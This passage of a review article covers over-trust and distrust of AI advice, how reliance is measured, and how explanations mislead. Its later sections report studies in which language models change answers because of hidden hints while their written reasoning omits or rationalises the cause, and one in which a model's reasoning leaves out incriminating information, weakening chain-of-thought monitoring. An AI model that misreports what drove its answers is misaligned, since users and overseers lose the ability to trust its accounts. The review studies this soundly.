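# Over-trust and distrust when AI systems give misleading explanations

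## Trust, reliance and explanation: what the terms mean and how they are measured

AI decision support is software that proposes an answer, a prediction or an action and leaves the final decision to a person. Its users include doctors, loan officers, drivers, soldiers and online shoppers. Many of these systems explain their advice, in the hope that users will follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. But an explanation can also lead users to misjudge the advice or the system, whether or not anyone intended it to. Users may then follow wrong advice, which researchers call over-reliance, or reject right advice, which they call under-reliance. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces the study of both errors to the computer-based decision aids of the early 1980s, whose users sometimes followed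 advice that was plainly wrong.

Suppose a traveller choosing a hotel finds a glowing review that seems genuine. A browser tool labels the review fake and colours the words that contributed most to that label. The label is the AI advice and the coloured words are the explanation. The traveller can't check whether the review is fake, so the coloured words serve as evidence. If they look like something a paid reviewer would write, the traveller may book elsewhere. But the words might look just as suspicious when the label is wrong. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) studied this situation in an experiment with 200 participants. Their paper, *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, introduced two of the field's most common measures.

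### Trust and reliance

Researchers distinguish trust from reliance, largely because of Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. Lee and See define trust as an attitude: a person's expectation that an agent (a machine or another person) will help with the person's goals when the outcome is uncertain and something is at stake. Reliance is what the person then does, such as leaving the autopilot on or changing an answer to match the machine's. Drawing on social psychology, Lee and See explain that beliefs about a system shape an attitude, which shapes an intention, which leads to behaviour only if circumstances allow. An operator who trusts an automatic controller may still leave it off because engaging it takes too long or requires more effort than it saves. People may also rely on advice from someone they do not trust. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a client who does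 not trust a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best available choice.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See picture this as a graph with the system's capability on one axis and the user's trust on the other. Trust matches capability along the diagonal, exceeds it above the diagonal (over-trust) and falls short of it below (distrust). Trust that is calibrated on average can still be too high or too low in particular cases. Suppose the hotel tool is right on 95% of long reviews and 60% of short ones. A user who trusts it equally on both has poor resolution, Lee and See's term for trust that changes little across a wide range of capability. They also ask how specific the trust is, meaning whether it attaches to a particular function of the machine at a particular moment or only to the whole machine over the long run.

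Over-trust goes with over-reliance on automation, and distrust goes with neglect of it. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called these failures "misuse" and "disuse". (They kept "abuse" for designers and managers who automate a job without considering the effect on the people who must supervise it.) They blamed disuse mainly on false alarms. If a fault occurs in one check out of a thousand, a detector that catches every fault and errs on just 1% of healthy checks will still sound about ten false alarms for each true one, so operators learn to ignore it. Lee and See illustrate misuse with a crew who let the autopilot fly an Airbus A320 into a crash, and with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system failed and then ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost the benefits the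 controllers could have offered.

Whether a person should follow an AI system's advice depends on how likely each of them is to be right. A system that is 65% likely to be right is a good guide for someone with a 50% chance of being right, but a poor one for someone with a 90% chance. In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) criticise earlier work for showing users the system's confidence while ignoring the user's own chance of being right, which people tend to judge badly. They estimated both chances for each case in an income-prediction task. In an experiment with 293 participants, interfaces based on comparing the two led to more appropriate trust than showing the AI's confidence alone, especially when the AI was wrong.

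Lee and See sort the information that supports trust into three kinds: performance (how well the system has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A track record informs users about performance. An explanation informs them about process, or at least appears to, and if the process looks sensible, they infer that the system is reliable.

In Lee and See's scheme, "distrust" just means too little trust. Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, think this conflates not trusting a system with actively distrusting it. Drawing on organisational psychology, they describe low trust as an absence of hope or confidence, and high distrust as the presence of suspicion and vigilance. One person can have high trust and high distrust at once. Someone who drafts every letter with a chatbot but checks every quotation in the drafts has both, which seems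 healthy. Peters and Visser argue that lowering trust in general would only reduce use of the system, whereas avoiding over-reliance requires users to notice reasons not to rely on it in a particular case. They cite experiments in which distrust improved memory and in which participants in a trusting frame of mind accepted more misinformation. They concede that support for two separate dimensions is limited, because work on this view in organisational psychology has mostly repeated common-sense assumptions and seldom tested them. The distinction does have a practical consequence for questionnaires, discussed below.

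### The kinds of explanation that users see

Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022) open their survey, *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*, with an official at a parole hearing who would release a prisoner, but whose AI system recommends refusal. Knowing the system's overall accuracy is of limited help to the official, because even a 99% figure does not show whether this prisoner is the one case in a hundred that the system gets wrong. The survey catalogues what designers have offered instead of overall accuracy, and four forms recur in experiments.

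Feature weights show how much each input pushed the output, and in which direction. In the parole case, the inputs might be age, offence and prior convictions. In a text, they are words. Schemmer and colleagues used LIME, a popular method for estimating these weights, and coloured each influential word to show the direction of its effect and its strength on a three-level scale. Highlighted image regions do the same for pictures. A heat map over an X-ray, for example, marks the areas that contributed most to the diagnosis.

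An example-based explanation shows the user the most similar case from the system's training data, sometimes next to the most similar case with the opposite outcome, and leaves the user to compare them. A counterfactual explanation is closely related. It describes a change that would have flipped the output ("if the defendant had been 29 instead of 26, the prediction would have been no reoffence").

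Written reasons are sentences in ordinary language. They are the easiest form to read, and the form in which the gap between a plausible explanation and a faithful one can grow widest. A plausible explanation sounds right to its reader; a faithful one reports what actually produced the output. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, manufactured explanations with the first quality and none of the second. Their participants judged whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last, with help from an AI system that did not exist. For each song the researchers picked a line of the lyrics at random, told ChatGPT that this line had most influenced the prediction, and asked it to write up the reasoning. Some of the results praised the singer's delivery, which a system working from lyrics, artist and country could not have known. None of the participants remarked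 on it. (Explanation methods in real use also produce unfaithful accounts, without anyone setting out to do so.)

### Right and wrong advice, right and wrong explanations

Advice and explanation can each be right or wrong, which gives four combinations. Here an explanation is right if it is both true of the case and faithful to the system, and wrong otherwise. The table uses the hotel review example again and assumes the review is fake.

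| Advice | Explanation | What the tool displays | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | "Fake", because the text praises the hotel without describing anything in it (true) | The user rejects the advice anyway |
| Right | Wrong | "Fake", because the text mentions a pool the hotel lacks (it mentions no pool) | The user notices the bad reason and throws out a good answer, or believes the reason and learns something false |
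| Wrong | Right | "Genuine", because the text is long and free of spelling mistakes (true, and what the tool weighed) | The weak reason should give the mistake away, but its truth may lend the mistake credit |
| Wrong | Wrong | "Genuine", because the text describes the view from the room (it does not) | A confident story carries the error past a reader who does not check |

In the wrong-advice rows, an explanation can alert people to the error if it is poor enough, or persuade them to accept the wrong answer if it looks credible. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) calls this a dilemma. The study's explanations always supported the answer shown, and participants who trusted the AI more performed worse. This is a correlation, so weaker participants may have trusted the AI more because they had less to go on.

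Right advice with a wrong explanation is easy to overlook because it does no immediate harm. Earlier research reviewed in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) suggests that users overlook it too, because they examine an AI system's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. The harm would come later, if a user has learned a false rule or come to trust a system that was right by luck. Few experiments deliberately vary whether the explanation is true, and *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) counts only three. Most studies vary only whether an explanation is present, so they mix the rows of the table in whatever proportions the AI system produces.

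### How researchers measure trust and reliance

The questionnaire is the oldest instrument. After finishing the task, participants in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment rated four statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a seven-point scale. The most common scale for trust in automation, the Checklist for Trust between People and Automation, has twelve items, five of which ask about distrust. Researchers often reverse the scores on those five and add all twelve scores together. Peters and Visser cite a statistical re-examination of the checklist in which the trust and distrust items formed two related but separate factors. If so, a single total might not show the effect of an explanation that made users both more watchful and more willing to use the system.

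Researchers can measure reliance on AI advice in several ways. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice. The switch fraction is the share of cases in which people abandon their first answer for the AI's. For numerical estimates, the weight of advice measures how far a person moves towards the advice. Someone who first guesses 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 150 has given it a weight of one half. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that these figures only describe how much people rely on the advice. To judge whether they should have relied on it, researchers also need to know which advice was right.

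Schemmer and colleagues built their two measures around that knowledge. A participant first answers alone, then sees the advice, then gives a final answer. The researcher sets aside the cases in which the first answer already matched the advice, since nobody can tell whether such a person relied on the machine or on themselves. Two kinds of disagreement remain:

Relative AI reliance = (cases where the person starts wrong, the AI is right, and the person switches to the AI's answer) ÷ (all cases where the person starts wrong and the AI is right)

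Relative self-reliance = (cases where the person starts right, the AI is wrong, and the person keeps the right answer) ÷ (all cases where the person starts right and the AI is wrong)

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge scores 1 on each. A low score on relative AI reliance indicates under-reliance, and a low score on relative self-reliance indicates over-reliance. An older measure, still widely used, ignores the answer a person gave before seeing the AI's advice. It counts every final acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance and every rejection of right advice as under-reliance. It therefore does not distinguish people who abandoned a correct answer because of the AI from those who would have been wrong anyway.

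In the hotel experiment, relative AI reliance was 29.6% without explanations and 38.9% with coloured words, a difference at the conventional threshold of significance (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, a change well within chance. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that explanations reduced under-reliance without simply making people more compliant. The results are consistent with that conclusion, but also with a modest increase in compliance whose effect on self-reliance was too small for a study of this size to detect. Average trust ratings were 4.45 without explanations and 4.40 with them, so someone who had collected only the questionnaires would have concluded that the explanations had no effect.

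Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure appropriate reliance by behaviour. Ten used relative AI reliance and nine used relative self-reliance. Thirteen reported over-reliance as a separate figure, but only eight did so for under-reliance. Twenty recruited lay people, often crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI system. In twenty, participants answered before seeing the AI's advice, as both relative measures require. However, Spillner and colleagues suspect that committing to an answer makes people reluctant to change it, and participants in their study switched in only about 8% of disagreements. A driver with two seconds to react gives no first answer, so researchers have to use cruder measures in that setting.

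### Why ratings and behaviour come apart

People's ratings of a system can change without their decisions changing. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system improved users' sense of how reliable it was but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they would rely on the AI did follow it more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Participants who made more use of the explanations also reported more reliance, while those who turned to the underlying evidence reported less.

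The two kinds of measure can even give opposite results. In the Eurovision study, 7 of the 40 people who saw bogus explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with 10 of the 40 who saw none. Yet the group with explanations gave the AI the higher trust score, a median of −0.22 compared with −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2. These results illustrate the problem more than they show its size, because neither difference was statistically significant, only 31 people filled in the trust questionnaire, and the explanation group had by chance done better on the songs before seeing any advice.

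Part of the reason is that the measures capture different things. A rating summarises a user's view of a whole system after using it, while a decision concerns one case and depends as much on the user's confidence in their own answer as on their opinion of the system. Effort and time pressure also affect behaviour independently of trust. Ma and colleagues' interfaces changed how appropriately people relied on the AI, but produced no statistically significant change in most of the participants' self-reported impressions. Even when trust and reliance are both high, they can still be misplaced. Raees and Papangelis describe users who trust a system because it agrees with them, and that trust is not evidence that they could spot its mistakes.

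### A worked example

Suppose a person and an AI system each face 100 decisions with two options. The AI is right in 80 and the person, working alone, in 60, and their errors are independent. Then both are right in 48 cases, only the AI in 32, only the person in 12, and neither in 8. Assume that the person keeps their answer whenever the AI agrees with it. Relative AI reliance starts at 0.75 and relative self-reliance at 0.5. A persuasive explanation then raises the first to 0.95 and lowers the second to 0.2. The right half of the table shows the same calculation for an AI that is right in only 60 cases.

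| Who starts out right | Cases (AI right in 80) | Team right before | Team right after | Cases (AI right in 60) | Team right before | Team right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 48 | 48 | 48 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Only the AI | 32 | 24 | 30.4 | 24 | 18 | 22.8 |
| Only the person | 12 | 6 | 2.4 | 24 | 12 | 4.8 |
| Neither | 8 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 78 | 80.8 | 100 | 66 | 63.6 |

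With the better AI, the explanation raises the team's correct decisions from 78 to 80.8, even though the person now catches only 2.4 of the AI's 20 errors instead of 6. The person agrees with the AI on 96 decisions, up from 86. With the weaker AI, the same change in behaviour leaves the team with 2.4 fewer correct decisions. For a person who is right 60% of the time, the explanation improves the team's accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 69% of the time.

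Whether the reliance in the left half of the table is excessive depends on the test. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists three tests used by researchers. By the first, acceptance is excessive when it exceeds the system's accuracy. The team over-relied from the start by this standard, because it agreed with the AI 86% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time. By the second, reliance is excessive if people accept wrong suggestions more often than right ones. The team passes this test both before (70% against 90%) and after (88% against 98%). The third makes the same comparison among disagreements only, and the team passes it too. Schemmer and colleagues instead consider reliance appropriate if the team beats both the person and the AI working alone. By this criterion the team fails when it gets 78 right, because the AI alone gets 80, and passes when it gets 80.8 right, although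 it has become worse at catching errors.

### Accepting more and judging better

In the example, the persuasive explanation raised acceptance in both kinds of disagreement, from 75% to 95% where the AI was right and from 50% to 80% where it was wrong. Such a general shift towards acceptance improves the team's results only if the AI is accurate enough. An explanation that helped people tell right advice from wrong, moving relative AI reliance to 0.85 and relative self-reliance to 0.7, would bring the team to 83.6 right with the good AI and 73.2 with the weak one, a gain in both cases.

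Telling the two apart in data takes care because summary statistics can disagree. In the example, the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice narrows from 25 percentage points to 15, while the odds ratio, which accounts for percentages bunching up near 100, rises from 3 to 4.75. Reporting both acceptance rates is therefore safer than reporting either summary statistic.

Real experiments show the same pattern. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced higher relative AI reliance than feature weights alone, and lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. The confidence intervals were wide (0.3 to 32.9% higher, and 1.0 to 24.6% lower), so the direction of each effect is more certain than its size. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested written explanations with advice presented either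 as one fused verdict or in separate parts. Explanations improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with the fused verdict and 3.8 with the separate parts. But their effect on acceptance did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice, and people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7% of the time) as without (40.0%). The study cautions against concluding from the gain that participants had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

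Other interface changes can move people in the opposite direction. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI system that played devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, regardless of how accurate it was. A system in the role of analyst, which supported the decision without making a direct recommendation, reduced both errors when the AI's performance was low. This is the only result among the roles tested that looks like improved discrimination.

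Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) formalize the distinction in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define the level of reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree. The appropriate level is that of an ideal decision-maker who uses all the available information perfectly. A person over-relies by following the AI more often than this and under-relies by following it less often. The reliance loss is the number of points the ideal decision-maker would lose if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person does. Any further points the real person loses are the discrimination loss, which comes from accepting advice in the wrong cases.

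In the worked example with the good AI, the ceiling is 92 right answers, assuming an ideal judge could always tell who is right. Before the explanation, the person follows the AI in 30 of the 44 disagreements, slightly below the ideal 32. If those 30 acceptances were perfectly placed, the person would get 90 right answers. The person's actual score is 14 points below the ceiling, so 2 of those points are reliance loss and 12 are discrimination loss. After the explanation, the person follows the AI in 40 of the 44. Perfect placement would now give only 84 right answers, so reliance loss rises to 8 and discrimination loss falls to 3.2. The fall in discrimination loss doesn't show that the person's judgement improved, because someone who follows the AI every time has no choices left to misplace and therefore no discrimination loss.

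The dependence on the machine's accuracy also affects how well experimental results apply to real systems. To collect enough errors to study, researchers often show participants a system that is wrong much more often than the real one. Schemmer and colleagues' classifier was right on 86% of reviews, but they chose the 16 reviews in the experiment so that it was right on half. Spillner and colleagues' invented system was also right half the time. At that accuracy, accepting more of the system's answers improves results little or not at all. If the two reliance rates from the hotel experiment carried over unchanged to the classifier at its full 86%, and people alone were right 55% of the time, the coloured words would raise the team's score from about 64 right answers in 100 to about 68, both far below the 86 the traveller would get by accepting every label.

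## How explanations come to mislead: proofs and tests on models

An explanation can mislead people without anyone intending it to, because it often comes from a different process than the advice does. In the hotel experiment, the colours came from LIME, which fitted a much simpler model to the classifier's behaviour on similar texts and displayed the simpler model's weights. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, treat this use of a second, approximate model to explain the first as typical of explainable AI. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that such an explanation must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the original model could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the system in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those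 are.

A language model needs no second model to explain its answers, since it writes its own reasons. But it may arrive at an answer first and then produce reasons to fit it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning from rationalisation by the route information takes. In faithful reasoning, information passes from the question through the written reasoning to the answer, while in rationalisation it passes straight from the question to the answer. The written reasoning may still lead convincingly to the answer in a rationalisation, so reading it does not reveal which route the model took. To find out, researchers have to change the question or the reasoning and see what happens to the answer.

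An explanation can be unfaithful to the system or false about the case, as the table above shows. It can also be irrelevant to the decision. Suppose the hotel tool correctly reports that it gave weight to the hotel's name, which appears as often in genuine reviews as in fake ones. That explanation is true and faithful, but it gives the traveller no reason to accept or reject the label. Most proofs and tests on models concern faithfulness, which researchers can often check without knowing the right answer to the case.

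### How perfect fidelity can hide a forbidden feature

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, gave the first formal treatment of misleading explanations. In their framework, an explanation is a simple model that users can read, such as a short list of if-then rules, and it imitates a model whose workings they cannot see. Fidelity measures how good the imitation is:

Fidelity = 1 − (expected disagreement between the explanation's output and the model's output)

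Fidelity is the share of cases on which an explanation's rules agree with the model, averaged over the kinds of cases that occur in the data. If the rules and the model disagree on 3 cases in 100, fidelity is 97%. An explanation is misleading if users who see it trust a model that does not deserve trust or distrust one that does, the two errors that explanations are supposed to prevent.

An explanation with high fidelity can still hide what a model is doing. Suppose a town has 1,000 defendants. The 500 from racial group A all live in the north, and the 500 from racial group B all live in the south. A model recommends jail for everyone in group B. The rule "jail those who live in the south" agrees with the model in all 1,000 cases, so its fidelity is 100%, yet it doesn't mention race. Rudin's argument still holds, because the rule and the model would disagree about a member of group B who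 lived in the north, but the data contain no such person. Now suppose that 20 people from each group live on the other side of town. The rule and the model disagree about those 40, and fidelity is still 96%. Only those 40 cases could reveal that the model uses race rather than location, and an average over all 1,000 gives them little weight.

Lakkaraju and Bastani's proof has the same structure, with two numbers that are always equal, one permitted and one forbidden. The model's output depends on the forbidden number and the explanation's output depends on the permitted one, so their outputs always match.

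A second theorem covers imperfect correlation. An explanation that is likely to mislead users exists if three quantities add up to no more than the disagreement those users will tolerate: the disagreement between the model and its best explanation, twice the disagreement between the model and the best substitute that avoids the forbidden features, and the fidelity lost by keeping those features out of an explanation of the substitute. For example, if the two disagreements are 1% and 2% before doubling the second, and the lost fidelity is 1%, the total is 6%, so users who are satisfied with 90% fidelity would accept the explanation.

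### The bail study

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested the idea on bail decisions, in which a US judge decides whether a defendant may go free until trial. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use and which it should leave out. Race and gender topped the list to leave out, and earlier jail terms and missed court dates topped the list to use. The researchers then built a model that did the reverse. The model consisted of readable rules, so they could show it directly to some participants, while others saw one of three explanations of it, with fidelities between 97.3% and 98.9%. Each of 41 participants saw one version and answered whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

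| What participants saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail terms and missed court dates | Would trust and deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| First explanation | No | No | 70% |
| Second explanation | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 88% |

Lakkaraju and Bastani calculate that the highest figure is 9.8 times the lowest. Participants' comments also suggest that race and gender determined their answers. But the groups were very small. The 9.1% figure is one person in eleven, and if one more person in that group had said yes, the ratio would have been about half as large. The gap between 70% and 88% amounts to one or two people, so it is weak evidence that the welcome features themselves increased trust.

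The participants were also students answering one hypothetical question, and none of them decided a case with the model's help. Lakkaraju and Bastani judged how much trust the model deserved by the answers of participants who saw the model itself. Those answers were about which facts a model may use, not about its accuracy, which was 83% on test cases. So the study shows that an explanation can hide something people object to, but not that it would lead them to accept more wrong advice. Six further participants could request explanations from different angles, such as how the model treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted it.

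An explanation can also make a model look worse than it is, an error the bail study did not test. Rudin believes this happened with COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race contributed to the fit even after accounting for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), however, COMPAS scores seem to follow a curve with age, and once analysts account for that curve, machine learning methods find no evidence for ProPublica's claim. Race may therefore have contributed to ProPublica's model without COMPAS depending on it.

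That does not make COMPAS trustworthy. One of Rudin's other objections is that it requires more than 130 inputs, so a 1% rate of typing errors would put at least one mistake in more than half of all forms. A reader of ProPublica's analysis could therefore have distrusted COMPAS a reasonable amount, but for a mistaken reason. Lakkaraju and Bastani's definition would not count ProPublica's explanation as misleading in that case, because it considers only whether the user's final verdict is right.

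### Tests of highlighted images and feature weights

One way to test an explanation method is to damage the model and see whether the explanations change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, did this for methods that highlight the image regions behind a classification. In one test they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. In the other they trained the network on shuffled labels, which it memorised, so it did no better than chance on new images. If an explanation reflects what the network has learned, it should look very different after either treatment.

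Two methods, Gradients and GradCAM, passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed, and in the first test their pictures hardly changed however much of the network the researchers randomised. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of its values (whether a pixel counted for or against the label) changed almost at once, but the outline of the photographed bird stayed visible, and a viewer could easily have mistaken the picture for a sensible explanation. Adebayo and colleagues compare the failing methods to an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any trained model. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reproduces the team's pictures of a handwritten zero, in which many methods gave sensible-looking highlights for a network that was no more accurate than chance.

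Passing the checks proves little, because even the most naive method should pass them, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out. A method can also be sensitive to the model and still produce irrelevant explanations. Rudin shows the same photograph of a dog twice, first with the evidence for "Siberian husky" highlighted and then with the evidence for "transverse flute", and the two look essentially the same. Such highlights show which part of the image mattered but not how the network used it. When researchers publish only the highlights for the correct label, readers can't see that the highlights for a wrong label may look the same.

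Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more general limit on feature weights. It applies to any method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most common. A method is complete if its weights add up to the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its average output over a set of reference cases. It is linear if, whenever features do not interact, each one gets the weight it would get on its own. For models as flexible as neural networks, someone who sees only these weights cannot, in general, do better than guessing whether increasing a feature would raise the output, or whether the model responds to that feature at all.

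A loan model with income as its only input shows how this can happen. Suppose the model gives an applicant who earns $40,000 a score of 60, while the reference applicants average 50. Completeness then fixes the weight of income at +10. But around $40,000 the score could be rising or falling as income increases, and the weight would be +10 either way. An applicant who takes "+10" to mean that earning more would help may therefore be wrong. A weight of zero can be misread too. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trial study that took weights near zero to show that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's results.

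The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every model, but the weights may still be a good guide to a particular one. Linear models are an exception, and for very small changes the gradient (the slope of the output at that point) gives the right answer. LIME is from a different family of methods, which approximate the model close to the case in question and become unreliable for larger changes. However, Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures of complete and linear methods in experiments on eight standard datasets. They recommend choosing a precise question and answering it by running the model many times with altered inputs.

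### Whether written reasoning mentions what drove the answer

Researchers can add a cue to a language model's prompt that changes its answer, then check whether its written reasoning mentions the cue. Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023, using cues such as an answer attributed to an expert. They found that models followed the cues but gave other reasons for their answers. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, tried the method on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

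Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reviews both studies and extends the test to 12 reasoning models with openly available weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and Young counted the hint as influential in those cases. Another language model then judged whether the reasoning openly depended on the hint. Overall, it did in 69.7% of those cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the difference. The kind of hint mattered more. Models acknowledged a stolen answer key in their reasoning 79.4% of the time, a Stanford professor's opinion 53.9%, and their own supposed earlier answer 35.5%.

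These percentages depend heavily on the judge. Young also used a second procedure that searched for telltale phrases and passed unclear cases to a panel of three models. This gave a rate of 82.6% overall and 97.3% for the professor hint. Much of the gap between the two methods probably arises because the phrase search counted any mention of the professor, while the first judge assessed whether the answer rested on the professor's opinion. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues, possibly because Young's hints were more explicit and the judge more lenient.

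Another reason for caution is that a model whose answers vary can choose the hinted option by chance, in which case the hint had no influence for its reasoning to mention. This could matter most for the hint about an earlier answer, which changed only 650 of 5,976 answers.

Users who read only the final answer learn still less. In a rough keyword search, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the information, though a brief answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) also found that models' replies to follow-up questions reveal less than their reasoning does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating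 information in its reasoning.

Most of these experiments use hints that lead to wrong answers. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers that compared harmful and helpful hints on 445 logic puzzles. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints and fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. If other models behave similarly, unfaithful reasoning may accompany right answers more often than wrong ones, and a user who checks only the answer would have no reason to suspect it.

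### Whether explanations help predict a model's behaviour

Hint tests become less informative as models improve, because a model that ignores the hint leaves nothing to measure. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore start from a different idea: a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will answer similar questions. In their test, the observer is another language model. It sees, say, a description of a patient and the first model's diagnosis, and predicts the diagnosis for a patient who differs in one or two respects. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

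Normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, the score is 30%, because they add 6 of the 20 points needed to reach 100%. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Scores ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations carried some information about its behaviour.

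Much of that information did not depend on self-knowledge. When the researchers replaced a model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the average score for OpenAI's GPT-5 family fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%, and the drop was smaller for the other four families. Most of the benefit seems to come from having a sensible case for the answer, whoever wrote it, which is quite different from an account of what produced the answer.

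Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observer models made the wrong prediction after reading it. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, depending on the model that gave them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run into four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

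Such cases, which resemble the bail model's hidden use of gender, were not typical. In the income-prediction task, changing education or occupation made misleading explanations more likely, but changing race, sex or age did not. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly struggling to describe how they weighed the relevant facts, rather than covering up a bias. They caution that their tasks gave the models no clear incentive to misreport, and that an average score offers little assurance where a single failure could be serious.

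### What tests on models leave out

None of these tests measures trust or reliance. A reader may ignore an unfaithful explanation, or draw the wrong conclusion from a faithful one. When the observers are language models, the results may not even show how useful explanations are to people. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave the prediction task to both language models and people. Explanations improved a weaker model's accuracy by about 31 percentage points on average and a stronger model's by about 15. Among 28 human volunteers, who predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet their average confidence in their predictions rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

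The volunteers' notes suggest how explanations can raise confidence without improving accuracy. Volunteers predicted well when an explanation stated a criterion that GPT-4 then applied to the next question. But some abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer. For instance, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer inferred that GPT-4 would say police work is dangerous.

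## Experiments in which an explanation defends wrong advice

Hong and Roth's volunteers only predicted GPT-4's answers. In other experiments, people have to make a decision themselves, like the traveller in the hotel example, and the system gives a plausible explanation for advice that is wrong or no better than chance. If people follow this advice more often than they follow the same advice without an explanation, the explanation has caused over-reliance. Few experiments make exactly that comparison. Some compare explained wrong advice with no advice at all, so they can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice.

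### Plausible explanations for random guesses

Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Unexplainable*, asked 162 people to help label data with a machine learning system called SAL3. Each participant made eight predictions, four on each of two topics. The possible topics were whether a person had a high risk of stroke, whether it would rain the next day at a place in Australia, and whether a water source was safe to drink. Participants made a first prediction, saw SAL3's, and chose whether to keep or change their own, rating their confidence before and after. SAL3 actually guessed at random, and the researchers selected cases so that half of its guesses were right.

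One group saw only the guess. The other group also saw an explanation that an algorithm had assembled from real records to fit the guess. The algorithm looked up the most similar past cases. If at least 60% of them had the outcome SAL3 had guessed, the explanation gave that percentage and listed the features the cases shared. For example, a participant might read that 86.36% of people with similar values were also at low risk of stroke. If fewer than 60% had that outcome, participants instead read a list of the case's features and a statement that different values would have led to the opposite prediction. SAL3 had not used any of the data in the explanations. The explanations also left out how many records the comparison covered.

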